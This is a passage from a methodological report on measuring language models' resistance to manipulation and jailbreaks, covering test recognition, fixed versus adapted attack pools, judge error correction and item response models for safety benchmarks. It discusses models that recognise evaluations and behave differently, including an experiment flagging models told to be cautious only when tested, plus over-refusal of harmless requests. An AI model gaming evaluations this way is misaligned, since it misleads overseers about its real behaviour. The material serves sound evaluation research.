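Suppose model G recognises 60% of scenarios as tests and gives in to 5% of those and 25% of the rest, for an overall rate of 13%. Model H recognises only 10% and gives in to 5% of those and 20% of the rest, for an overall rate of 18.5%. G looks harder to manipulate, but in ordinary use, with no test to recognise, it would give in more often than H (25% against 20%). Recognising tests can also make a model look easier to manipulate than it is, if it complies more readily because it treats the scenario as fiction and expects no real harm.

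It is hard to correct after the fact for a model recognizing that it is being tested. Noël studied a technique for detecting this recognition from a model's internal activity and found that the results depended heavily on the wording of the example prompts. An evaluator can look for remarks about testing in a model's written reasoning, but only if the model produces reasoning and the developer reveals it. The competition switched reasoning off for ten of its 13 models. Dropping the trials in which a model mentions a test leaves each model with a different set of items and misses any recognition that the model doesn't put into words.

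A better check is to write each item in two versions, one with obviously artificial details and one as close as possible to real use, and see whether the gap between the models changes. The competition allows only a loose comparison of this kind. Attempts succeeded 2.5% of the time in coding scenarios, which the researchers built from real coding sessions, and 4.8% in other tool-use scenarios, which relied more on simulated material. The models therefore resisted more often in the more realistic scenarios. Realism may not explain the difference, however, because the tasks also differed, and Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding scenarios may resemble the models' safety training.

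### Fixed and adapted attempts

An evaluator can give every model the same manipulation attempts or let an attacker adapt them to each model. Chouldechova and colleagues treat attacks developed on the target itself and attacks carried over from another model as ways to estimate different quantities. Which quantity is appropriate depends on the threat the evaluator is studying.

Fixed attempts show which model gives in less often to a particular set of messages. This comparison is relevant when an attacker plants one instruction on a web page without knowing which agents will read it. Adapted attempts show how much an attacker who knows the target can achieve with a given amount of effort. That comparison is fair only if the attacker has the same budget for each model, measured in tries, hours or money.

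The two approaches ranked the same competition models as most resistant, but differed on which was most vulnerable. The Claude models were the most resistant under both, followed by Grok 4 and the GPT models. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most vulnerable by a wide margin when participants could adapt. On the fixed pool, 45% of attempts succeeded against it, compared with 51% against Nova 1 Premier and 53% against Qwen3 VL.

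Participants in the live competition chose their own targets, so some models received more attempts than others. This matters most for measures that can only rise with more attempts, such as the share of scenarios broken at least once. Participants broke 13 of the 37 scenarios on Opus and all 37 on Gemini, but Gemini also received 63% more attempts.

Fixed pools also go out of date. Dziemian and colleagues cite work in which adapted attacks easily got past defences with a reported attack success rate of 0%. They kept most of their pool private but gave each participating developer the attempts made on its own models. A developer that trains on those attempts could improve its score on the same pool without making its model much more resistant to new attempts.

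### Remedies

Balanced sourcing means taking equal numbers of attempts from each model, or giving each model's attempts equal weight. With equal weights, Opus's rate on the competition pool would rise from 2.5% to about 5% or more, mainly because its own 44 attempts would count for a thirteenth of the total. Equal numbers can be hard to collect. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) set a target of 50 questions per model on each topic, but some models rarely gave biased answers and still had fewer than 50 after 20 rounds. On race, the gap was filled with questions developed against Qwen2.5-7B, a weaker model.

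They also note that many of the questions they discarded were relevant and well written but hadn't produced a biased answer. Keeping such items is a more thorough solution. If the evaluator writes or samples the attempts before testing any model, and keeps those that fail, the test's contents don't depend on any model's weaknesses. The evaluator will need more items, though, because many will have no effect on strong models.

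With a pool of successful attempts, the evaluator can recompute the ranking leaving out each source in turn. When comparing two models, it makes sense to drop the attempts that came from either one. The published figures allow a rough version of this check for Opus. Its own attempts made up 1.6% of the pool but accounted for at least a third of its failures. Without them, its failure rate falls from 2.5% to 1.7% or less.

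The same calculation helps with newer models. Of the attempts in the pool, 16% worked on Gemini 3 Pro, which wasn't in the competition, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. This comparison puts the older model at a disadvantage, because 344 of the attempts had been chosen because they worked on it. But even if all 344 had worked again, removing them would only lower its rate to 37%, so the selection of attempts can't account for most of the gap. It may also be wise to remove attempts chosen for other models in the same family, because those chosen for Sonnet worked better on Opus than those chosen for any other model except Opus itself.

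Random item effects deal with the uncertainty that comes from sampling. On the logit scale, the evaluator can split each result into a model part, an item part and an interaction, as in generalizability theory:

logit P(model i gives in to attempt j) = mᵢ + aⱼ + cᵢⱼ

Here m is the effect of the AI model, a is the effect of the attempt, and c is the interaction between them. The statistical model treats a and c as random draws from a population of attempts. When both AI models face the same attempts, a cancels out, so the uncertainty about which one is more manipulable comes largely from c.

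Researchers often include the term a and leave out c. Barr, Levy and colleagues showed by simulation in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing* (2013) that leaving out such a term can produce "catastrophically high" rates of false positives when the same items appear in every condition. Długosz and colleagues also left such a term out of their equation, but they calculated uncertainty intervals by resampling whole problems, which lets differences between problems widen the intervals.

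Estimating c takes repeated trials. *DEPART* (2026), an analysis of 7 models on about 18 benchmarks in 54 languages, treats the pairwise interactions as random, which pulls poorly measured ones towards zero. It leaves out the three-way interaction because, with only one observation of each combination of model, benchmark and language, that interaction can't be separated from noise. An evaluator who runs each manipulation attempt only once per model can't separate c from noise either.

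*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends a simpler method for two models, which is to compare them on each manipulation attempt and treat the differences as the sample. If one person wrote many similar attempts, the evaluator should first average the results of those attempts, or add a random effect for the writer.

None of these calculations can correct a biased pool of attempts. Random effects assume that the attempts are a representative sample of the population of interest. If the evaluator kept only the attempts that had worked on one of the two models, the comparison would be biased, and random effects would widen the margin of error without removing the bias.

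## Scoring errors that differ between models

Two models that give in to manipulation equally often can get different scores if the judge makes more mistakes on one model's replies than on the other's. A fair sample of attempts doesn't prevent this.

A judge's true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of manipulated responses that it flags as manipulated. Its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of the other responses that it flags anyway. If α is the share of a model's responses that really were manipulated, correct flags make up TPR × α of all responses and false alarms make up FPR × (1 − α), so

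expected rate = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues apply this formula to two models that both give in half the time. The judge is right about 80% of each model's responses, yet the expected scores are 0.46 and 0.60. Those figures imply a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 for the first model, and 0.90 and 0.30 for the second. Out of 1,000 responses from the first model, the judge flags 380 of the 500 manipulated ones and 80 of the other 500, for a total of 460. For the second model it flags 450 and 150, for a total of 600. The judge flags the second model's responses more readily, so it misses 70 fewer manipulated ones and raises 70 more false alarms. Its accuracy is the same for both models, so an evaluator who checked only accuracy would not notice that its errors differ.

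False positives matter most when models rarely give in. Suppose two models each give in 1% of the time and the judge catches 90% of those cases. If its false-positive rate is 1% on one model and 4% on the other, the expected scores are 1.9% and 4.9%.

### Correcting the scores

An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can solve the formula for α:

α = (rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For the first model this gives (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.5, and for the second (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.5. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to model judges and work out how uncertain the result is:

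variance of α ≈ [rate(1 − rate)/n + α²·TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ + (1 − α)²·FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀] / (TPR − FPR)²

Here n is the number of responses the judge scored, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of manipulated and other responses that people labelled to estimate the error rates. With 2,000 scored responses, the first model's raw score of 0.46 has a 95% margin of error of 2.2 points. Dividing by 0.60 widens that to 3.6 points. If the error rates are estimated from 100 labelled responses of each kind, the margin grows to 9.9 points.

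Estimating error rates on one model and reusing them for the other saves on expensive labels, but it can make the comparison less accurate. In the example, applying the first model's rates to the second gives (0.60 − 0.16) / 0.60, or 73%, which would widen the false gap between the models from 14 points to 23.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports the same failure in real data. Two LLM judges read the reasoning that Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B gave on multiple-choice questions, with the final answer removed, and decided whether it led to the right answer. On biology questions, Mistral Large, one of the judges, accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct responses but only 74.6% of Gemma's. The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen under each method.

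| Method | Gemma's lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | +4.8 | |
| Judge's raw scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Corrected with Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Corrected with each model's own error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

PPI++ starts from a model's accuracy on the labelled responses and uses the judge's scores only to adjust it. It was the only method to put the models in the right order, though it overstated the gap. Some of the judge's apparent errors may be defensible, because Fiedler told it to reject faulty reasoning, which can still lead a model to the right answer.

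### Style, length and self-preference

Judges can misclassify replies written in a model's habitual style. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case in which two judges, one rule-based and one using GPT-4, often marked Claude 2.1's distinctive safe reply as harmful. The judges rarely made this mistake on other models. Output length may also matter. An earlier study found lower attack success rates when models wrote longer outputs, plausibly because judges' error rates change with length.

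*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four judges against human labels of responses from four open-weight models. On unaltered harmful requests, one judge correctly classified 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. The judge would be more accurate in ordinary use, because people labelled only responses that another model judge had flagged, which left out most of the easy refusals. The researchers also then balanced the harmful and harmless responses, which contributed to the lower accuracy.

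When an evaluator counts a goal as reached if any of many attempts succeeds, each extra attempt adds a chance of a false alarm as well as a chance of real success. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, a method that relied on drawing many responses had the highest raw success rate but the lowest rate after the researchers accounted for false alarms.

Model judges can also favour their own work. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 models judge one another on tasks that a program could check. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to wrongly pass code that had failed a test when the code was its own as when it came from an unrelated model. Of GPT-5's verdicts on those tasks, 97% were correct, so high accuracy doesn't rule out this bias. But on a medical benchmark, Llama 4 Maverick was less lenient with its own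 answers than with those of unrelated models.

The bias extends to models from the same developer. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, collected 9,312 judgments from four model families and found that a family's answers got 6.7 points more support from its own judge than from the other three. They compared different judges on the same family's answers because comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for others mostly measured which family wrote better answers (a correlation of 0.95). Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers.

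These studies measured the quality of answers, so they don't show how large the bias would be in a manipulation test. But a Claude judge could plausibly make Claude look more resistant than GPT, and using a judge from a third developer is easy.

If a judge's errors on one model are concentrated in a few items, those items will work differently for that model, which is called differential item functioning. Errors spread evenly over the model's replies will not show up as differential item functioning.

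### Studies of judge reliability

Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six published methods of deciding whether a jailbreak worked. Five of them need a general-purpose model as judge, and Mu used the same model for all five so that differences between them would come from the procedure. The best method, JADES, splits each harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores the response on each. It agreed with human labels on 92.3% of 400 responses from four older models. StrongReject, which checks for a refusal and then rates how specific and convincing the response is, agreed on 89.5%.

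The second dataset contained 330 responses from GPT-4o mini, none of them refusals. JADES agreed with the human labels on 95.2% of them, and JailbreakBench's single overall verdict agreed on 85.5%. The published figures imply that JailbreakBench flagged about 85 responses as successes, close to the 73 that people counted. But about 30 of its flags were false alarms, and it missed about 18 real successes. These errors nearly cancelled out here, but they would not for a model that gives in much less often.

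JADES's designers built the first dataset, but JADES also came first on the second, so being tested on its designers' own data probably doesn't explain its lead. The main gap for comparing models is that Mu's headline figures pool the target models, so they can't show whether a method makes more mistakes on one model than on another.

A small change to an LLM judge's instructions can alter its marks. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) tested seven judges with four versions of each set of instructions: the original, one with typos, one with extra line breaks and one with synonyms. They fitted a graded response model, which extends item response theory from pass/fail results to marks on a scale. In this model, each response has the same latent quality in every version, but each version has its own discrimination and thresholds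 between marks. Differences between the versions' parameters therefore reflect the wording and not the responses.

A judge had to meet two standards. The spread of quality among responses with the same mark could vary by no more than 10% between versions, and at least 70% of the variance in estimated quality had to reflect real differences between responses. No judge met both standards on all 20 criteria, which covered summaries, dialogue, general answers and images. GPT-4o met both standards on six.

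Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, objects to the second standard because the percentage depends on how much the responses differ in quality as well as on the judge. Zhu shows the problem with a related reliability coefficient. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked short science answers against ten-point checklists. It accepted 10.4% of the points that were missing and rejected 0.1% of those that were present, yet the coefficient was 0.522 for its verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones. The coefficient therefore did not reveal Haiku's leniency, which Zhu could measure only because the correct verdicts were available.

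### More items or more judges?

A longer test doesn't remove a judge's leniency towards a particular model. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, uses generalizability theory with judges in place of task formats. When N items and J judges score every model once, the error variance in comparing the models is

V(model × item)/N + V(model × judge)/J + V(remaining error)/(N × J)

Adding more items cannot reduce the middle term, because N does not appear in it. With one judge and unlimited items, the generalizability coefficient cannot exceed V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × judge)].

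Anand estimated these variances from 350,000 judgments of 42 systems (14 models, each with three prompt set-ups). On questions from the chatbot benchmark MT-Bench, marked from 0 to 5, the ceiling for a single judge was 0.60 when the panel included all nine judges, among them an outdated model and a deliberately weak one, and 0.798 when it included only the six current judges. A single judge therefore couldn't reach the conventional standard of 0.8, however many items were used, but five judges could reach it with 30 items by scoring each response three times. On the other three question sets, the ceiling for one current judge was between 0.83 and 0.93.

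With a fixed procedure, only adding judges can reduce the middle term, but a better procedure can reduce the variance itself. The ceiling rose to 0.986 when judges chose the better of two responses instead of giving marks, although being shown first raised a system's win rate by 8.6 points. In a manipulation test, judges may likewise disagree less if they are asked which answer a reply finally endorses rather than how manipulated the reply seems.

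Adding judges averages out only the errors they don't share. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, judges were sometimes almost unanimous and still disagreed with the human labels. Anand found that open-weight judges from different families disagreed with each other roughly twice as much as judges from the same family, so a panel from one developer is less varied than its size suggests.

### Building a human-labelled sample

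To correct shared errors, the evaluator needs human labels for each model in each task format, because a judge that scores single replies accurately may make mistakes on long conversations. The evaluator should first write down what counts as manipulation, then draw responses at random from the test itself, including ones the judge did not flag. At least two people should label each response without seeing the model's name or the judge's score.

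Spreading the labels over many items helps. In Zhu's experiment, five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of Haiku's 85 errors, so a sample drawn from a few items could badly misjudge the error rates. Models that rarely give in need a different sampling plan, since 450 random responses from a model that gives in 2% of the time would contain only about nine manipulated ones. The evaluator can label extra flagged responses, as long as the calculation gives them less weight to offset their higher chance of selection.

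Suppose the evaluator wants to measure the gap between Chouldechova and colleagues' two models to within 10 points, and the judge has scored 2,000 responses from each model. Lee and colleagues' formula gives how many labels this requires, assuming they are split evenly between manipulated and other responses. The second row of the table assumes a better judge.

| Judge's TPR and FPR | Labels per model | Margin with the correction | Margin from the same number of random labels alone |
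|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 and 0.16 on one model, 0.90 and 0.30 on the other | 450 | ±10 points | ±6.5 points |
| 0.95 and 0.05 on both | 50 | ±10 points | ±20 points |

Two models in three formats would require 2,700 human labels with the weaker judge, so the evaluator would do better to ignore that judge and report the human labels. The better judge saves a lot of work, but 50 labels would include only two or three of its mistakes, so 100 or more would be safer.

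If a judge is equally accurate on both kinds of response, the correction can improve on the human labels alone only when that accuracy is above about 85%. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies, and none was good enough to improve on the human labels. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

### When people disagree

The correction treats human labels as the truth, and Lee and colleagues assume that people agree or have a rule for settling disagreements. In Awuni and colleagues' study, the two annotators whose labels the researchers kept agreed on 66.5% of 400 comparisons. Agreement was better on the first of Mu's datasets (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.823, where 1 is perfect), but Mu still had to decide how to classify "partially successful" jailbreaks, and counted them as successes.

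Manipulation tests have their own borderline cases, such as a reply that concedes the user may be right and then repeats the original answer. The choice of rule for scoring these cases can reverse a ranking, as it did for GPT-5.6-Luna and Qwen3.5-397B on Yang and colleagues' logic puzzles. More labels or a better judge can't settle which rule is right, so the evaluator should report the results under each rule.

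## Item response models fitted to safety test results

Once a judge has scored every response, the results form a table with a row for each model and a column for each item, with a 1 where the model resisted and a 0 where it gave in. The average of a model's row is the share of items it resisted. An item response model uses the whole table to estimate how hard each item is, how sharply it separates models and how resistant each model is.

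### Fitting the curve

The analyst has to estimate both the models' resistance and the items' properties from the same table, since neither is known in advance. One method starts with a rough guess at each model's resistance, θ, and finds the difficulty b and discrimination a for each item that make the observed results most probable under the logistic curve. It then holds those item values fixed, re-estimates θ for every model, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, use this method and note that it can converge on values that aren't the best ones. Another method, marginal maximum likelihood, assumes that θ follows a bell curve across models, estimates the item values on that assumption, and then estimates each model's θ.

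The table doesn't fix the zero point or the unit of the scale. Adding 10 to every θ and every b leaves the differences θ − b unchanged, and so the predictions stay the same. Doubling every θ and b while halving every a also leaves the predictions unchanged. Analysts therefore set the scale by convention, often by giving a reference group of models an average θ of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A θ of 1 then means one standard deviation more resistant than that group's average, and the same model would get a lower θ if the reference group were more resistant.

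Once the items are on one scale, models can be compared even if they took different tests. Suppose every item has a discrimination of 1. Model A resists 73% of the time on items with a difficulty of −1, and model B resists 50% of the time on items with a difficulty of 1. The logit of 73% is about 1, so A's θ is about −1 + 1 = 0. The logit of 50% is 0, so B's θ is 1 + 0 = 1. B is more resistant despite its lower success rate. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (Kang, 2026) finds that simple averages rank systems badly when the systems take different items and the items vary a lot in difficulty. Putting the two sets of items on one scale requires some models that took both sets, or some items that appear in both.

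The comparison also requires each item to be equally difficult for all models with the same θ. If B's developer had trained it on similar attempts, the harder items might have a difficulty of only −0.5 for B. B's true θ would then be −0.5, below A's, but the calculation would still estimate it as 1.

Takayama and Shimizu had a related problem when they combined two leaderboards' results on the knowledge test MMLU. One leaderboard recorded the probability each model gave to the right option, and the other only whether the model's answer was right. The 22 models on both leaderboards tended to get higher ability estimates from the right-or-wrong records. Much of the gap probably came from the type of record, since a model that gives the right option 60% probability gets full credit when only its top choice counts. Fitting one curve to both sets of results put them on a common scale but did not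 make them equivalent.

### How many traits do safety tests measure?

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted these curves to answers from 192 chat models on eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items. The models had between 1 billion and about 1 trillion parameters and included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Five benchmarks test whether a model refuses harmful requests. The other three are OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether a model answers harmless requests that look harmful; Health-ORSC, which covers health requests; and TruthfulQA, which tests truthfulness. Each model answered each item once, and each benchmark's own judge scored the answers.

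The researchers fitted each benchmark separately, which gave every model eight ability estimates. They then ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with complete scores to see whether fewer traits could explain the correlations among the eight estimates. One trait explained 47% of the variance and fitted badly, with an error index of 0.32 (below 0.06 counts as a close fit). Two traits explained 69% and three explained 77%. Only the three-trait solution passed the usual threshold of 0.95 on another fit index, with a value of 0.97.

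They named the three traits refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Refusal strictness has three of the harmful-request benchmarks at one end and OR-Bench-Hard at the other. Models that scored well on two of those three, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, tended to score badly on OR-Bench-Hard (correlations between −0.67 and −0.77), which means they also refused more harmless requests. Strictness was moderately correlated with contextual harm (0.65) and almost uncorrelated with truthfulness (0.01).

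The evidence for the third trait is weaker. One standard check supported only two traits, as did one criterion when the researchers fitted all the items together. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues therefore conclude only that there are at least two. The two benchmarks that define contextual harm, AdvBench and Health-ORSC, are also the only two in the study scored by matching strings of text, so the third trait may partly reflect the scoring method.

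A single safety score averaged from the eight benchmarks would therefore have no clear meaning. The eight ability estimates had an average pairwise correlation of only 0.10, and a model could raise its average by refusing more requests of every kind. Reversing OR-Bench-Hard before averaging makes the score more coherent, and the ranking from 25 random items then correlates at 0.82 with the full ranking, up from 0.65. But a model can then raise its score by refusing harmless requests, so a higher score no longer means a better model.

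The study shows that evaluators shouldn't assume resistance to manipulation is a single trait, but it can't show how many traits are involved because it did not measure persuasion or sycophancy. A "robustness" score that averages jailbreak refusals, resistance to flattery and acceptance of valid corrections could combine tendencies that are unrelated or opposed. Huang and Zhang's results suggest that this is a real risk, since how far models yielded to a user's opinion was unrelated to how far they yielded to a challenge.

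### Item information and adaptive tests

How much an item tells the evaluator about a model depends on how close the outcome is to a coin toss. Under the two-parameter curve, the item's information is

I = a²P(1 − P)

where P is the model's chance of passing. An item with a discrimination of 1.5 gives 0.56 units of information about a model that passes it half the time, and 0.11 about a model that passes it 95% of the time. The standard error of θ is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information. Twenty-five such items would give a standard error of 0.27 for the first model and 0.61 for the second, so the evaluator would need about five times as many items to measure the second model equally well.

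Adaptive testing uses this. After each response, a program updates its estimate of θ and picks the most informative item at that level. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried it on models they had not used to estimate the item parameters. On HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, about ten adaptive items, 97–99% fewer than the full benchmarks contain, predicted the full score with 18–34% less error than ten random items. The resulting model rankings correlated with the full rankings at 0.92 to 0.94. The advantage over random selection soon shrank as items were added, and with 50 items random selection did at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks.

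*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment on six benchmarks. Only one of them, HarmBench, was also in the larger study. The table shows how well rankings from a small number of items correlated with rankings from the full benchmark.

| Benchmark | Models | Items in full | Items used | Adaptive | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
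| AIR-Bench 2024 | 82 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 77 | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 77 | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 29 | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| HarmBench | 77 | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 29 | 11,435 | 3,000+ | 0.82 | 0.97 |

Adaptive selection worked very well on AIR-Bench and poorly on SafetyBench, where about 556 random items were enough for a correlation of 0.90. This is probably because the researchers held back ten models for testing, which left only 19 to estimate the properties of 11,435 items. But they also had only 19 for WMDP, where adaptive selection did slightly better than random selection, so the number of models can't be the whole explanation. The two studies also disagree about HarmBench. They used different models and different measures of success (error in the predicted score in one, rank correlation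 in the other), and either difference could explain the disagreement.

Spagliardi and colleagues also argue that ability estimates separate models whose plain scores are bunched near 100%. On Anthropic Red Team, 67 of the 77 models scored above 0.95, yet their ability estimates ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Much of that spread comes from the logit scale. On 1,000 items, a score of 0.957 (3.1 in logits) means 43 unsafe responses, and a score of 0.999 (6.9 in logits) means one. A second unsafe verdict would lower the 6.9 to 6.2. The models near the top may really differ, but their order depends on a few responses and on whether the judge classified those responses correctly.

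Adaptive tests carry a further risk when used to compare two specific models. Each model gets its own selection of items, so an item that is unusually hard for one may not appear in the other's test. The comparison then depends entirely on the items working the same way for both models. Spagliardi and colleagues warn that an item's difficulty and discrimination depend on which models are in the study.

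### Response patterns that don't fit

A fitted item response model also predicts which items a respondent is likely to pass, so the evaluator can look for odd patterns. For example, an AI model with a θ of 0 might face two items with a discrimination of 1.5, one easy (b = −2) and one hard (b = 2). It has a 91% chance of passing the easy item and failing the hard one, and a 0.2% chance of the reverse. Both patterns give a success rate of 50%. Person-fit statistics compare the probability of a respondent's whole pattern with what is normal for its ability. Examiners use them to look for cheating and careless answers.

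Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used one such statistic to look for models that behave differently when they know they are being tested. In the system prompt, they told models that an evaluation was under way and to be as cautious as possible. They set the threshold to flag 10% of ordinary models. The statistic flagged 28 of 31 runs when the instruction applied only to the model's weakest category of harm, and 29 of 30 when it applied only to prompts with a trigger phrase. It flagged only 11 of 31 when the instruction applied to every item, because a model that is more cautious on every item looks like a normal model with a higher θ. Comparing θ with an earlier estimate for the same model caught 84% of those runs. Models that had learned in training to hide the behaviour might be harder to catch than models following a prompt.

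In a manipulation test, a model might resist difficult attempts and give in to easy ones for several reasons. It might recognise some of the scenarios as tests, or its developer might have trained it heavily against flattery and neglected false authority. Evaluators can use the statistic to decide which models' responses to read, but not to determine which explanation is correct.

The same study found a simpler threat to comparisons between named models, which is that a model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. One model, accessed through a commercial interface, scored differently than it had two months earlier on 33.6% of TruthfulQA items, compared with the 2.0% expected from resampling.

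### When too much resistance is also a failure

The ordinary item response curve rises with θ, so more resistance always counts as better. Items on which the AI model should change its mind do not fit easily into this scheme, because the chance of passing them falls as resistance rises.

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, propose a curve with two sides for measuring tendencies such as risk aversion, where both too much and too little can cause failure. Each item has a band of suitable levels, from l to u, and the chance of success is the product of a rising curve and a falling one:

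P = A × 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − l))) × 1/(1 + exp(−a(u − θ)))

The factor A makes P equal to 1 in the middle of the band. The slope is also steeper for narrow bands, which keeps P close to 50% at the edges. With a basic slope of 1 and a band from −1 to 2, a respondent at 0.5 is certain to succeed, one at 2 succeeds 55% of the time, and one at 3 succeeds 14% of the time. If u is infinite, the falling part disappears and the formula becomes the ordinary two-parameter curve.

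Openness to influence seems to suit this form. Suppose θ runs from rigid to gullible. If the user brings a new lab result, a model passes the item when its θ is above a lower limit. If the user merely insists, it passes when its θ is below an upper limit. If the user offers a real but weak reason, the model should become less confident but keep its answer, so it passes only when its θ is between a lower and an upper limit.

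If a test had only the first two kinds of item, the evaluator could use ordinary curves that rise for some items and fall for others. Items like the weak reason require the two-sided formula, but it still places each model at a single point between rigid and gullible. No single point can represent a model that ignores evidence but gives in to flattery, because it fails in both directions. That model would need separate scores for openness to evidence and openness to pressure.

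Romero-Alvarado and colleagues named sycophancy as a tendency of this kind but did not test it. They measured preference for red or blue, risk aversion, introversion, and the habit of answering beyond one's knowledge. They gave twelve models about 250 questions on each tendency, with system prompts that pushed it to one of seven levels. The estimated levels usually matched the prompted ones closely, with correlations of 0.9 or more in most cases, although one model's introversion barely responded (0.12). Adding these tendencies to 18 ratings of the abilities a question demands slightly improved predictions of which questions a model would get right. On six benchmarks written for other purposes, predictions for an unseen benchmark improved by 0.019 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

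Their method suits small studies because GPT-4.1 read each item and set its band from a written rubric, without using other models' results. An evaluator can therefore place a single model on the scale without testing dozens of others, but the placement is accurate only if the bands are. For a follow-up, *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) had one model write 8,376 items with intended bands and another work out the bands from the finished items. Both edges matched exactly for 30.5% of the items and came within one level for 83.2%, on a scale with only seven levels. The battery covers 28 tendencies, including conformity and agreeableness, but not openness to persuasion. None of its items has a band with two inner edges, so the battery doesn't yet test the feature that makes the formula attractive here.

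### How many models does a fit need?

Estimating item properties from other models' results requires many models. Takayama and Shimizu found in simulations that the error in estimates of item difficulty and discrimination shrinks with the square root of the number of distinct models, so halving the error takes four times as many models. By this rule, item errors in a study of 20 models would be about 2.6 times as large as in a study of 134. The difference is probably larger, because the researchers fitted the rule to samples of 100 or more.

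Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested methods for fitting item response models. They simulated 18,000 conditions based on six language-model benchmarks, using three versions of the response curve and four estimation methods. The classical methods could become impractical on large benchmarks. The methods that could handle large benchmarks sometimes gave unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few models or when the models' abilities did not follow a bell curve. Both conditions are likely in manipulation research, because studies cover few models and models from one developer may have similar scores.

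Discrimination is especially hard to estimate reliably. Suppose an evaluator tests six models, and the three most resistant pass an item while the other three fail it. A vertical step fits these results perfectly, so the estimated discrimination grows without limit, even if the split was luck. Analysts deal with this using regularisation, which assumes that extreme values are unlikely.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested how much regularisation helps by splitting their models into two random halves. They picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half and measured their discrimination again in the other. Without regularisation, the items kept 28% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench. With it, they kept 68% and 76%. So even with regularisation and well over a hundred models, about a third of the apparent discrimination of the best AdvBench items disappeared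 in the second half.

Richer data can partly make up for a shortage of models. Takayama and Shimizu ran simulations that started with 100 models with only right-or-wrong results. Adding 50 models with recorded answer probabilities improved the item estimates slightly more than adding another 100 with only right-or-wrong results. *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (2026) gets extra information from which wrong option a model chooses. Both methods need multiple-choice items, so they don't help with free conversation or agents. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) puts uncertainty intervals around the ability estimates, which at least shows which pairs of models the data can separate.

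### Ability and success rate are different quantities

Even a well-estimated θ may not measure what the evaluator wants to know. Jo and Wilson stress that ability is defined by the item response model, while accuracy is an average over a set of questions. In their demonstration with seven small models, one Qwen model was equally accurate on two tasks but got a lower ability estimate on the task with easier questions.

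When every model has a result on every question, ranking models by estimated ability instead of plain score often makes little difference. Jo and Wilson's two methods mostly put the models in the same order, and in Spagliardi and colleagues' study the correlation between ability and plain safety score was at least 0.97 on every benchmark. But ability estimates and plain scores can diverge for whole families of models. When Takayama and Shimizu analysed MMLU's questions on government and politics, models with similar average scores received different ability estimates, and the models derived from Mistral mostly formed a separate band.

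The divergence arises because the two-parameter curve gives more weight to items with high discrimination. In the same MMLU data, 121 of the 270 high-school mathematics questions had an estimated discrimination of zero, so they counted towards accuracy but not towards ability. An evaluator can avoid unequal weights with the Rasch model, which gives every item the same discrimination. A model's total score then contains everything the test can tell about its ability, a property that Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter, lists among the reasons for the Rasch model's special status. Models that take the same items then rank in the same order by ability as by success rate. But Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that discriminations varied about tenfold within each benchmark, and a statistical test rejected equal values on all eight. (A criterion that penalises extra parameters more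 heavily preferred equal values on seven.)

The item weights for a manipulation test depend on which models are in the table, not on what users will encounter. Suppose one kind of false-authority message works on only one model, which resists almost everything else. These items will have low estimated discrimination because a highly resistant model fails them while weaker ones pass, so the failures will barely reduce that model's θ. Someone about to deploy the model would want to know about these failures, and its plain success rate would count each of them in full.

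## Differential item functioning: finding items that favour some models

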